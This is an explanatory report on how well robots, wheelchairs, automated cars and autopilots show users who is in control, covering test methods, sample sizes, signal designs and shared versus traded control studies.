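A high score is not evidence that people will understand a machine. Jalaeian and colleagues call for research into how well the principles work in practice. For now, inspection is a quick way to find obvious omissions before running a user test.

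### Asking users who is in charge

The procedure from the cruise control study, in which the experimenter pauses the task and covers the display, would work for most robots. However, asking people to name the mode partly tests their vocabulary. A rider who has never heard of "obstacle avoidance mode" may know perfectly well that the chair is steering. Three plain questions get closer to authority:

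- Who is steering now?
- What will happen if you let go?
- Who can stop it?

The testers should work out the correct answers for every mode beforehand, and use the robot's log to determine which mode it was in. While Rolland is going round an obstacle, for example, the chair is steering, letting go of the joystick will stop it, and both the rider and the software can stop it. A rider who is wrong only about who is steering can still stop safely, but won't understand the chair's movements. In a car with lane keeping, knowing what happens after letting go of the wheel may matter most, because the car will stay in its lane in one mode and drift out of it in another.

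The wording of the question has to suit the person and the machine. "Let go" might become "step back" for a worker beside a robot arm, or "stay where you are" for a pedestrian. If the robot treats silence as consent, the question should be what will happen if the person does nothing.

Testers should pause shortly after every kind of authority change, including those the robot makes by itself. They should also pause when nothing has changed, or people will learn that a pause means a new mode. Asking each question first with the display covered and then with it visible shows whether the display corrects a wrong belief. People may not notice a display in ordinary use even if they can read it when told to look, so the answers they give with it covered are the more realistic measure.

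Questions also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. After the first pause, participants know what the test is about and will probably pay more attention to who is steering. Each person's first answer is therefore the most informative, so the order of the changes should vary between participants. It would also be sensible to have a second group use the robot without pauses, and to record only what they do.

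### Why answers and behaviour can disagree

Testers should record where people look, where they put their hands and feet, and how quickly they respond when the robot hands over a task, but this behaviour is hard to interpret on its own. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, give the example of a driver who answers a text message while using a system that requires supervision. The driver may think that the car is driving itself, or may know that it isn't and text anyway. Another driver may be mistaken about the mode but still watch the road, by chance or because the interface happens to encourage it.

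*A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* keeps mode confusion, the wrong belief, apart from mode error, the wrong action. Recording both beliefs and actions separates cases that need different remedies:

| | Acts appropriately | Acts inappropriately |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Design works in this situation | Person takes a risk knowingly, is distracted or can't respond in time |
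| Wrong answers | Person is safe by luck or habit | Person is confused and acts on it |

A test that recorded only behaviour would count the people in the lower left cell as successes. They may be the most important to find, because they are safe only by chance and could be at risk in slightly different circumstances. For example, a rider who wrongly thinks the chair is steering but keeps a hand on the joystick out of habit is safe until they reach for their shopping.

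Users can also answer wrongly either because they don't understand how the modes work in general or because they don't know which one is active. Plum and Shi distinguish these two kinds of knowledge, and Mauro makes a similar distinction. Testers can tell which kind is missing by asking a few general questions about the modes before the session starts.

Plum and Shi knew of no standard way to measure awareness of driving modes. A year later, they were still working on a review of definitions and measures, *Systematic Literature Review on Mode Awareness Definitions and Measures in Automated Driving* (Plum and Shi, 2026). Until there is a standard, a manufacturer that reports a rate of confusion should also publish the questions testers asked, when they asked them and how much practice people had, because readers need these details to compare one robot with another.

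### How many people should take part?

Suppose that 30 people try a robot and none of them makes a mistake about who is in charge. If the true share of users who would make the mistake is p, the chance that n people all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

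With 30 people, p is about 9.5%, so nearly one user in ten could be confused even if nobody in the test makes a mistake. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend a simpler formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The upper limit is about 3/n, or 10% for 30 people. Testers would need about 300 people and no mistakes to bring the limit down to 1%.

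| People tested | Highest rate compatible with no mistakes | Chance of seeing a mistake that 10% of users make | Chance of seeing a mistake that 1% of users make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 65% | 10% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 96% | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Almost 100% | 95% |

A test with 30 people is a good way to find common misunderstandings, but it provides little evidence that rare ones don't exist. A test with 300 people can support the claim that at most 1% of users misunderstand the design, but only if all 300 answer correctly. If one person makes a mistake, testers would need about 470 people to support the same limit.

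Asking 30 people ten questions each is less informative than asking 300 people one question each, because a person who misunderstands the robot will tend to get several answers wrong, just as one who understands it will tend to get several right. The participants also have to resemble the eventual users. Testing 300 engineering students would reveal little about how an 80-year-old with poor eyesight will understand a wheelchair.

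Most companies won't test 300 people after every software update, so they need to choose the situations for a smaller test carefully. The sequences that a model checker produces are a good source because they lead to moments when the machine's behavior differs from what a plausible user would expect. Testers could stage the Rolland wheelchair's sequence in an afternoon. They would put one box in plain view at a safe distance and another beside the chair, behind the rider's head, then ask the rider to turn right and pause the test when the chair stops.

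## Do lights, sounds and displays tell people what a robot may do?

Most robot lights show what the robot is doing or that something has gone wrong, and people can often read those states correctly. Hardly any show what the robot is allowed to do without asking. Some displays in cars and cockpits come closer to showing this, but drivers and pilots often miss or misread them.

### What a signal of authority must convey

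To know where they stand with a robot, users need four pieces of information:

- which mode it is in now
- who can change that mode
- what would change it
- what the robot will do if they do nothing

The two wheelchairs announce a detour in the same recorded voice, although one waits for consent and the other treats silence as approval. The chair that waits could display "Waiting. Push the joystick to go left. The chair will stay here until you do." The other could display "Going left in five seconds. Pull the joystick back to stop." Both messages cover all four points in 15 words or fewer.

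A coloured lamp on the armrest would distinguish the two cases only for a rider who had learned what the colours mean. It would also look the same to the rider and to passers-by, although the rider may be able to stop the chair and a passer-by may not.

An operator's screen can show more detail. *Mixed Reality Teleoperation Assistance for Direct Control of Humanoids* (2024) describes a panel that is visible to the person steering a humanoid robot with virtual-reality controllers, but not to bystanders. A small robot icon is green while the software is assisting and white when it is not. A bar fills as the assisted task proceeds, and the icon turns white when the bar is full, so the operator can anticipate the change of mode. The panel also highlights the buttons that direct the assistance.

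### Lights that show a robot's state

Much of the early research on robot lights concerns CoBot, a wheeled robot that ran errands in a university building. *Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights* (Baraka and Veloso, 2020) asked 38 people with expertise in robotics, design or engineering to match light patterns to three situations. The participants preferred a pulsing red light when something was blocking the robot, a slow blue one when it was waiting for a person, and a bar that filled up during a task.

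Another 42 people, few of whom had ever worked with robots, watched nine videos of CoBot and chose among four explanations of its behaviour. They were right 76% of the time with the lights on and 56% with the lights off. In one video, the robot had delivered a coffee and stood still because it was waiting for the recipient to confirm that the task was over. This case comes close to a question of authority, since the robot could not close the task by itself, and the lights seemed to help about as much there as in the other videos. But the lights showed only that the robot was waiting. Viewers could get what it was waiting for from the list of answers, which people who meet the robot in a corridor would not have.

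Baraka and Veloso also parked CoBot by an elevator, where its screen asked for someone to press the button. 17 of 30 passers-by helped when its blue light was on, against 7 of 30 when it was off. The light may have shown people that the robot needed help, or it may just have drawn their eyes to the screen, and Baraka and Veloso credit both effects. A third group who saw a meaningless light could have shown how much each effect contributed.

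Colour alone conveys less. In *The Power of Color*, Pörtner, Schröder and colleagues (2018) had 56 people choose colours for videos of a robot that was working, had an error or needed help. Green got more than 60% of the choices for a working robot, and red got more than half for an error. For a robot that needed help, the choices split about equally between red, orange and yellow. The split came from disagreement between people rather than random choices, since 46% picked the same colour for all three videos of a robot that needed help, slightly more than for the other two states. Few chose blue, the colour that CoBot's experts had preferred for waiting.

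### LEDs compared with speech, gaze and gesture

In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) compared lights with a much richer set of signals. Their robot was a wheeled base with a built-in LED strip. For the richer signals, they mounted a small humanoid called NAO on the base. NAO could look, point, gesture and speak.

The robot communicated five messages in each way: that it was idle, wanted attention, was about to turn, had an error or could not get past an obstacle. After each message, participants chose one of six interpretations, such as "announced to turn" or "operated normally", and rated how hard the message was to understand. The analysis covered 97 people who watched videos online and 139 visitors to a science museum in Munich, who watched the real robot in groups of 5 to 30. In the museum, a researcher steered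 the robot and triggered its messages by remote control.

The table shows four of the messages. The percentages combine the online and museum results.

| Message | LED strip | Humanoid | Correct with LEDs | Correct with humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants attention | Fast white pulse | Waves and asks for assistance | 39% | 85% |
| About to turn | Yellow light sweeps along the strip | Looks and points left, says "Turning left" | 33% | 77% |
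| Error | Red pulse | Shakes its head, crosses its arms, reports an error | 77% | 91% |
| Obstacle | Red pulse | Looks and points at the obstacle, asks people to clear it | 77% | 54% |

People recognised the red light as a sign of trouble much more often than they recognised the yellow sweep as a turn signal. Schreiter and colleagues suggest that red is familiar from traffic lights and household devices, while the yellow sweep is based on car indicators and may lose its meaning away from the road. Even the humanoid's 77% for turning may overstate how well people understood the signal, because participants only had to recognise a turn, not its direction.

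The LEDs' apparent advantage on the obstacle message depends on the scoring. Schreiter and colleagues counted "error" as the correct answer, so someone who heard the robot ask for help and answered that it wanted attention was marked wrong, though they had arguably understood the robot better than someone who saw a red light and chose "error". When the humanoid pointed at the obstacle without speaking, only 28% chose "error", and some took the gesture for a request for attention.

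Across all the messages, the average share of correct interpretations fell from 0.65 online to 0.35 in the museum, and it fell more for the LEDs than for the humanoid. These averages are lower than the percentages for the separate messages would suggest, so the two sets of figures probably rest on different counts. Noise, distraction and awkward viewing angles may explain much of the drop. But people online could replay a video, while museum visitors saw each message live, and the two groups were different people, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the robot being physically present.

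Schreiter and colleagues recommend lights to show a robot's status and richer signals to show its intentions. This seems sensible, although their conclusion that LEDs are "equally effective" for errors is hard to reconcile with a result of 77% against 91%.

None of the five messages concerned authority. A person who recognises that a robot is about to turn may still not know whether it will give way, whether they can stop it, or whether it is waiting for somebody's approval. The spoken obstacle message came closest because it included "I cannot move until the way is clear", which explains what will happen if nobody helps. But none of the six answers let participants show that they had understood this.

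People seeing a light meant to show a robot's authority for the first time would probably not understand it. Red already means trouble to most people, but no colour means "this robot will act unless you object". Words would probably work better because people don't have to learn a code to understand them. The results are much weaker evidence about regular users. A wheelchair rider who sees the same light every day might read it perfectly after a week, and an experiment with museum visitors can't rule that out.

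### Do pilots notice mode displays?

Pilots are a good test of whether practice solves the problem, because they are trained to read their displays and use them constantly. A modern airliner's flight guidance system typically has more than 20 modes, and a line at the top of the main flight display usually names the active ones.

In one simulator experiment, 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew an hour-long scenario with a series of difficult automation events while researchers tracked their eyes. The pilots monitored basic flight parameters much more than the mode indications, and often failed to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. In another eye-tracking experiment, crews kept track of the autopilot in various ways and relied little on the mode display.

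This habit can be reasonable, because a pilot can often work out the mode from what the aircraft is doing, and the altimeter is worth watching anyway. It fails when two modes look the same from the cockpit, as they did during the MD-88's climb.

A more noticeable display should help pilots who don't look at it, but it may not help those who look without understanding. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) tested green borders that appeared around key information, such as airspeed or altitude, after the autopilot changed mode. Pilots looked at the display with borders more often and for shorter periods. They may have taken in the information more quickly, or the borders may just have kept catching their eyes.

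*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* warns against reading too much into such results. Pilots can look at an indication without understanding it, as two robot operators did in Mercier and colleagues' experiment. They can also be aware of information they have not looked at directly. To find out whether the borders reduce mode confusion, researchers would also have to ask pilots what the autopilot was about to do, or watch how they used the controls.

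### Can sound, touch and peripheral vision help drivers?

Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested an interface much closer to a full signal of authority. Forty drivers used a simulator with Level 2 automation that sometimes stopped working. Each driver attended three sessions in three weeks, and the first and last included a half-hour drive with 20 events. In four of these events, the automation returned control of the steering, or of both steering and speed, to the driver.

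One group had a plain display that showed which systems were on. The other group had the same display with several additions:

- A cloud appeared on the instrument panel as the automation approached one of its limits, and grew and turned from yellow to red.
- A message named the reason and what to do about it, for example to slow down to 85 km/h for a sharp bend.
- Two descending notes meant that the driver had to steer, and three meant that the driver had to control the speed as well.
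- The steering wheel was stiffer while the automation was steering, and jerked three times when it stopped.

These additions covered the current mode, what was about to change it and what the driver had to do, but they improved driving only in fog. There, drivers with the richer display strayed about 0.30 metres from the lane centre after the automation stopped, compared with 0.43 metres for the others. There was no clear difference in sharp bends, in traffic jams or where the road markings had disappeared.

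In fog, drivers with the richer display looked at the instrument panel no more than the others did, so Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that these drivers noticed the cloud in peripheral vision. This is plausible, but the notes and the jerks in the wheel could also explain the benefit in fog, because the experiment tested all the additions together. It's also unclear why the same signals would help in fog but not in a bend.

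The richer display had a modest effect on what drivers knew about the automation. They did reliably better on two of 12 questions: whether it could handle any bend, and whether the cruise control could brake to match any vehicle ahead, however slow. With 12 questions, there was nearly an even chance that luck alone would produce at least one such difference.

Drivers in both groups did badly on the braking question, averaging 3.8 with the richer display and 2.0 with the plain one, where 10 was a fully accurate answer. Most drivers apparently still believed the car could brake for anything ahead of it, although they had read about its limits in a tutorial and experienced them in the simulator. The driver who waited for a Tesla to brake for a deer may have had the same belief.

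The automation also started steering again by itself after a bend, which is an indirect mode change. After the last session, drivers with the richer display scored 6.3 out of 10 on whether this happened and the others scored 4.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers never paused the simulation to ask who was steering, so the experiment can't show whether the richer display reduced mode confusion during the drive.

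The warnings lasted about 20 seconds before bends, but only three seconds before fog or missing road markings. Monsaingeon and colleagues think three seconds may have been too short to read the message. A sound or a jerk in the wheel can make a driver take over in that time, but the driver is unlikely to absorb a sentence explaining why.

### Turquoise lamps on automated cars

Displays inside a car don't tell pedestrians whether the person behind the wheel is driving. Marker lamps are meant to show this from outside. SAE International's guidelines for these lamps, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), were first issued in 2019 and revised in December 2025.

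A United Nations task force is drafting a regulation on marker lamps for automated cars. Under the specifications in *ADS marker lamps* (2026), by the vehicle-lighting expert group GTB, cars would have turquoise lamps at the front and rear that come on automatically, and only in fully automated mode. The specifications forbid manual switching, which is important because a driver who controlled the lamps could mislead others about whether the car was driving itself.

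The UN's working party on vehicle lighting discussed a first draft of the regulation at its autumn 2026 session. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rules, Japan wanted to finish it without delay, but the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about the colour. The chair asked for an official document for the next session, so there is no agreed UN regulation yet. Even if countries adopt one, it may let each of them forbid the lamps. UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* includes a proposal that would allow this and require automated cars to keep the lamps off wherever they are forbidden.

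There is little evidence that the lamps make roads safer. *ADS Marker Lamps* reports that when Mercedes-Benz tested them on public roads in Germany and the United States, they did not impede traffic or put other road users at unnecessary risk. Customers also liked them. This is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from a company with an interest in the technology, and the lamps might be harmless without improving safety. The tests don't show whether pedestrians understood what turquoise meant or made better decisions because of it.

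The carmakers' organisation OICA opposes making the lamps compulsory. GlobalAutoRegs' *Position paper on ADS marker lamps* lists its objections, including that nobody has demonstrated a net safety benefit, that people might attack or rob marked vehicles, and that signals could be faked. Carmakers would have to pay for the lamps, but they seem to be right so far about the lack of a demonstrated safety benefit.

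Supporters also cite other benefits, including public acceptance, easier enforcement and smoother passage for emergency vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026). The enforcement argument is fairly strong even without experiments. A police officer who sees someone behind the wheel reading a phone needs to know whether that person is supposed to be driving, and the officer can learn in training what the colour means.

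The lamp could correct pedestrians' belief that eye contact with the person in the driver's seat means the car will stop. It would not show whether the car had detected them or would give way. Some pedestrians might step into the road more readily because they expect an automated car to brake.

A car with no lamp lit would be harder to interpret than one with its lamp on. It could be under manual control, in Level 2 with the driver's hands off the wheel, or driving itself in a country that forbids the lamps. It could also be an older automated car without lamps, or one whose lamp has failed.

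The table compares several of these signals on the four points that a user needs to know.

| Signal | Present mode | Who can change it | What would change it | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red pulse on a service robot | Only that something is wrong | No | No | No |
| Spoken request to clear an obstacle | Yes | Anyone who can clear the way | Yes | Yes |
| Humanoid operator's panel | Yes | Partly, through highlighted buttons | Yes, when the task ends | No |
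| Richer display in Monsaingeon's simulator | Yes | Partly, by telling the driver to take over | Yes | Not directly |
| Turquoise marker lamp | Yes, while lit | No | No | No |

The spoken request works best, although it needs no special technology. But it is used in an easy case, because the robot is already standing still and only one thing has to happen before it can move.

### What extra signals cost

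Users have to learn each new signal, and it can interfere with the signals they already know. CoBot's progress bar originally had a red background, which confused people in the building because they had learned that red meant the robot was blocked. Baraka and Veloso changed the background to dark blue. Schreiter and colleagues' robot used nearly the same red pulse for an error and for an obstacle, though a bystander might do best to keep away from a faulty robot and to help a blocked one.

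Cars already have many lights. ADAC's *Marker Lights for Automated Driving*, a position paper from the German motoring club, calls for marker lamps with a colour and shape that nobody could confuse with existing lights, and with enough distance from the other lamps. Where a marker lamp and an indicator share a space, one proposal would turn off the marker lamp on the side where the indicator is flashing. A cyclist on that side would then know that the car was turning, but might not be able to tell whether a person was driving it.

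Signals can also make people trust a machine more without improving it. In Monsaingeon and colleagues' experiment, both groups of drivers had the same automation, but trust rose between the first and last drives with the richer display, by a median of one point out of ten, and did not rise with the plain one. Drivers with the richer display also reported a higher workload, though it was low for everyone. Similarly, people who watched CoBot with its lights on reported a larger rise in their trust in robots than those who watched it with the lights off, although the two groups ended up trusting robots about equally.

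Monsaingeon and colleagues see the extra trust as a benefit because it could make the technology more acceptable. They may be right, since a driver who is warned before the automation stops has good reason to trust it more than a driver who isn't. But if a display shows most of a car's limits, drivers may learn to assume they are safe when they see no warning, which would make the remaining limits more dangerous. In the San Antonio crash, for example, no signal warned the driver that the cruise control would not brake for a stationary vehicle. Testers could check for this effect by including a limit that the display doesn't show and measuring how late drivers react.

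### Choosing signals

The best-supported choice, as in the cruise control experiment, is to reduce the number of modes before adding any signals.

Lights suit the few states that people already recognise, such as red for a fault and green for normal operation, with one meaning for each colour. The evidence for this is fairly good, though it comes mostly from videos and European participants. Words are better when a person has to do something or when the robot will act unless someone objects. Schreiter and colleagues' results support this for requests and turns, but only indirectly for authority. Spoken words can be hard to hear in a noisy factory, and a deaf pedestrian can't hear them at all, so a robot in a public place should also display them.

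A change that needs a quick response should reach the user through touch, sound or peripheral vision as well as text. This has weaker support, since the richer display in the simulator helped only in fog. It may still be worth doing in a car, where the driver's eyes have other work. (Force through a joystick or steering wheel can also be part of the control itself, which raises different questions.)

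Each mode should also have its own visible signal, so that users never have to notice that a light has gone out. The pilots who took minutes to realise that an indication had vanished are good evidence for this. The light that Bredereke and Lankenau proposed for the Rolland wheelchair would break this rule, because it would be off both when the rider was steering and when the bulb had failed. A light with two colours would avoid the problem.

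Designers should test a signal on the real machine, in the place where people will use it. A good score in an online survey is not enough to approve it, given the drop from 0.65 to 0.35 in the museum. Researchers could easily test whether a signal tells people what a robot may do. They could take two identical wheelchairs, one that waits for consent and one that treats silence as approval, and give some riders a coloured lamp and others a written message. When the chair announced a detour, they would ask each rider what the chair would do if the rider did nothing, and then let the rider see what it did.

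## Is authority clearer when control is shared or when it is handed over?

Handing control over usually makes authority clearer than sharing it, because only one party is in charge at a time, but this helps only if the person notices the handover. When a person and a machine steer together, there may be no simple answer to who is steering. However, in one simulator experiment, drivers reacted faster and felt more in control when they shared the steering than under traded control, in which full control passes between the driver and the automation.

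### How a machine can reverse a command

Software can share control by blending two commands into one. Suppose that a wheelchair rider and the chair's software each give a command between −1 (fully left) and +1 (fully right). A common formula for the resulting motion is:

motion = β × user's command + (1 − β) × robot's command

The weight β lies between 0 and 1, and a higher β gives the user more influence. The table shows what happens when the rider pushes fully left while the software commands a full right turn.

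| β | Calculation | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (+1) = −0.6 | Left at 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (+1) = 0 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (+1) = +0.6 | Right at 0.6 |

The rider makes the same push each time, but the chair goes left, stays put or goes right. A display labeled "shared control" would be accurate in all three cases but would not show the rider which one to expect.

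The rider also cannot work out the weight β while they and the software agree. If both commands are fully left, the chair goes fully left whatever β is. The weight affects the chair's movement only when the two disagree, so the rider can discover it only when they already need to know it.

Keeping β above 0.5 ensures that a full push by the rider always determines the direction, but it doesn't protect a rider who pushes gently. If a rider with weak hands can only manage −0.3 and the software's command is +1, the chair will still go right unless β is above about 0.77. A better rule would let the software weaken the rider's command but never reverse it, with any exceptions, such as emergency braking, explained to the rider beforehand.

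*Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer* argues that displays for shared control should show how a new command would affect the robot's plan, as well as how the robot is controlling its current action. On a wheelchair with blended control, the display could use an arrow to show where the chair would go if the rider pushed left now, which would be much easier to understand than a value of β.

### Can motion show what the robot has understood?

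A related problem arises when a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a tissue that is close to a cup. The arm begins to help, but the shortest path to the tissue looks much like the shortest path to the cup. The user can't tell whether the robot has chosen the right object, so they keep pushing the joystick.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, propose that the arm should move in a way that makes its choice obvious. The software estimates from the joystick how likely each object is to be the user's goal. It then scores possible movements by how close they bring the arm to the likeliest object and by how clearly they single that object out. The measure of clarity is:

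legibility = log P(movement | chosen object) − log P(movement | most confusable alternative)

P is the probability that a person heading for the object would make that movement. A score of zero means the movement would suit both objects equally well. The designer chooses λ, the weight given to legibility. At λ = 0 the arm takes the efficient path, and at higher values it may swing out to one side at first so the user can see where it is going.

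The robot's share of the control also varies. With the settings that Liu and colleagues used, the rule is:

β = 0.6 − 0.4 × α × γ

The factor α rises from 0 to 1 as the robot's confidence in its choice rises from 60% to 100%, and γ rises from 0 to 1 as the arm approaches the chosen object. The user's weight is therefore 0.6 when the robot is unsure or the arm is far from the object, and falls to 0.2 when the robot is certain and the arm is close.

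This range is wide enough to reverse a user's command. At 80% confidence, α is 0.5. Midway through the approach, where γ is also 0.5, β is 0.5, and a user's full push against the robot cancels out the robot's command. Closer to the object, the robot's command outweighs the same push. Liu and colleagues describe the user as having full control when the robot's confidence is low, but even then 40% of the command comes from the robot.

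The user can recover by pushing the joystick in the other direction. The software treats joystick movements as evidence, so this should lower its confidence and raise β again. But the rule also gives the robot more authority as it moves the arm closer to the object it has chosen, which creates a loop that works against the user.

Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, warn about this kind of loop. If the software decides how much to help based on motion that its help has already changed, a faulty assistant can make its own interference look acceptable. They propose comparing the actual motion with a model of what the pilot and aircraft would do without assistance, and limiting how far the two can drift apart. This worked in simulations of an F-16's pitch control, though the pilot was also simulated.

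#### What letting go of the joystick means

When the user of Liu and colleagues' robot lets go of the joystick, the blending rule stops applying and the robot takes full control. The idea is that people will let go once they see that the arm is heading for the right object.

People also let go because their hand is tired, they have dropped the controller, or they want the arm to stop. This matters especially in a system meant for people with motor impairments. The formula gives the robot full control on release no matter how unsure it is, so a robot that was 51% confident that the user wanted the tissue would carry on by itself. Letting go of the joystick on the Rolland wheelchair stops the chair, so anyone who used both machines would have to remember that letting go has the opposite effect on each.

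The arm would be safer if it stopped when the user released the joystick, unless the user had already pressed a button to accept the robot's choice. But pressing a button takes extra effort for someone who finds movement difficult, which might cancel some of the method's benefit. Designers could at least require high confidence in the robot's choice before treating a released joystick as permission.

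#### What users understood

Liu and colleagues first tested the method with 20 people, who used a game controller to move a dot towards one of two neighbouring objects on a screen. Halfway through each of 15 attempts, the simulation paused so that participants could say whether the robot had understood them and which object it had chosen.

| | Efficient path (λ = 0) | Medium legibility (λ = 5) | High legibility (λ = 10) |
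|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Identified the robot's choice | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Average rating for intuitiveness (1–10) | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Average rating for collaboration (1–10) | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

When the robot took the efficient path, people identified its choice about half the time, no better than guessing. A moderately legible path solved most of that problem. A highly legible path added little, and some participants found it too assertive.

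Another 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible motion raised the average rating for intuitiveness from 5.08 to 8.25 and reduced joystick effort by 27%, though each reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. Liu and colleagues did not stop the arm mid-motion to ask what people had understood, because doing so could have been dangerous.

This is good evidence that motion can show which of two objects a robot has chosen, but not that people know how much authority the robot has. Nobody asked the participants what would happen if they pushed the other way or let go, and they may have used less effort partly because they let go more often.

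The experiments also did not test what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong object. Legible motion should make the mistake easier to spot, but β would be close to its minimum as the arm neared that object, so the user would notice the mistake when their joystick had the least effect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make a wrong choice harder to ignore.

### Sharing the steering or taking turns

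In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared shared and traded control directly. Twenty-four drivers wearing virtual-reality headsets overtook slower traffic on a simulated country road. The car kept to 50 km/h, so the drivers only had to steer. In every automated drive, the automation failed without warning and steered towards a motorcycle, and the car would crash unless the driver intervened.

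In the shared version, known as haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel, so the driver could feel any conflict between the two. In the traded version, the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres, roughly the effect of hanging a 100-gram weight from the side of the wheel. When the driver's force had stayed below this threshold for a second, the automation gradually resumed steering.

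The low threshold makes it easy to take control but also to lose it by accident. A driver who relaxed their grip just after swerving round the motorcycle could return the steering to the automation, which would be an indirect mode change.

Drivers reacted to the failures faster in the shared version, stayed further from a collision and needed less peak force. George and colleagues detected reactions differently in the two versions, so some of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement.

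Drivers also gave the shared version higher ratings for having enough control, understanding the automation and working together with it. Their ratings for feeling responsible were fairly high and about equal in both versions, perhaps because the researchers had told them beforehand that the automation could make mistakes and that they had to intervene. One driver described being a supervisor in the traded version and a driver in the shared one. Another felt less responsible on realising that the car could finish a manoeuvre without help, and also when the shared steering seemed to force a move.

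Contrary to George and colleagues' prediction, drivers tended to report more control in drives where they had reacted more slowly to the failure. Feeling in control may have made them complacent, although that doesn't fit with the shared version, in which drivers felt more in control and also reacted faster. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control. The result may also be due to chance, because they tested 15 relationships between ratings and behaviour.

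If the result is real, asking people whether they feel in control is an unreliable way to judge a design. Drivers' sense of being understood by the car was equally unreliable. They felt better understood when the car's steering force opposed theirs less, although it was following a prerecorded path and took no account of what they intended.

The experiment is weak evidence about drivers in general because the participants were 23 to 36 years old, mostly students and academics, and many had little experience of automated cars. It is also not a fair test of traded control as a whole, because the traded version gave drivers no warning, no request to take over and no confirmation of who was steering. George and colleagues chose simple versions of both shared and traded control to try out their evaluation method, and say that neither represents the state of the art.

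### Drivers may not know which arrangement they have

Real cars use both arrangements, and their owners often confuse them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, surveyed 1,260 regular users of partial automation in cars from Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Tesla. The Ford and Nissan systems stay on when the driver moves the car to one side of its lane. The Tesla system switches off lane centring until the driver reactivates it. The General Motors system also stops centring the car, but can resume by itself once the driver has returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering.

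According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), most drivers thought their car kept helping them steer, whether or not it did. A Tesla driver with that belief might edge away from a lorry and then wait for the car to carry on steering. This could help explain some crashes in which Tesla drivers left the road after accidentally switching off Autosteer.

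The type of system was still related to what drivers said they would do. IIHS showed them a video of a pickup towing a trailer close to their lane. Compared with the other owners, those whose cars had shared steering were 40% less likely to expect to pass it hands-free, and 48% less likely if the pickup was weaving. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers hesitate to intervene when they know they will have to switch the system back on each time. This is plausible, but the drivers were only describing what they would do, and Ford buyers may differ from Tesla buyers in other ways.

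Shared steering has one clear advantage here. If every car allowed it, the common belief would be correct.

### A shared-control wheelchair in a corridor

*CoNav Chair* reports a trial in which 21 people without disabilities drove a wheelchair down a narrow corridor, round eight whiteboards and two inflatable dummies. Each person made two runs with manual control, two with autonomous control and two with shared control.

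| | Manual | Autonomous | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total collisions | 27 | 158 | 18 |
| Collisions per run | 0.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Average time per run | 92.1 seconds | 72.8 seconds | 72.5 seconds |
| Runs that ended early because of a collision | 2 of 42 | 2 of 42 | 5 of 42 |

Shared control was as fast as autonomous control and had far fewer collisions, which shows the value of letting a person correct a poor navigator. But the autonomous mode was a weak baseline, since it hit something nearly four times in 25 metres. Manual control is a more useful comparison, and the difference in collisions between shared and manual control was not statistically significant (p = 0.126). Everyone also drove in the same order, with manual control first and shared control last, so they had practised on the same course four times by the time they used shared control.

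The chair blends the path implied by the rider's joystick with the path its software has planned, rather than blending motor commands. It then follows the combined path while trying to avoid obstacles. The weight given to the rider's path depends on how many joystick commands they have given within a certain time. Several small nudges could therefore change the route more than one long, firm push, which few riders would guess.

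The chair also responded to the joystick with a delay. Some riders pushed harder because nothing seemed to happen, and then the chair turned too far. "By the time it responded, I had already adjusted again," one said. The researchers attribute the delay to the hardware, but when a push has no immediate effect, the rider can't tell whether the chair is slow, is overriding the push or has given it a low weight.

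Fifteen of the 21 riders preferred shared control, six preferred manual and none preferred the autonomous mode. They were not asked who was steering at any given moment, so the trial supports shared control as a way to drive but gives little evidence about whether it makes authority clear.

### When the operator and the software keep taking over

Traded control can become confusing when either party can take over. In *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) had 12 operators drive a robot around a university building in a mock search for disaster victims. In one condition, only the operator could switch between manual and autonomous driving. In a "mixed-initiative" condition, the software could also switch if it calculated that the robot was making poor progress towards its goal.

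Control changed an average of 9.1 times per run when only the operator could switch it, and 15.1 times when both the operator and the software could. The software made 3.4 of those 15.1 switches, so the operators made about 11.7. That is more than they made when only they could switch, probably because they were often taking control back from the software.

The software compared the robot's movement with an efficient route to the middle of each room. When an operator left that route to read a hazard sign up close, the software switched to autonomous driving and headed for the middle of the room. The operator then switched back to manual and tried again. The software already waited a couple of seconds after each change before switching again, but the conflicts lasted longer than that.

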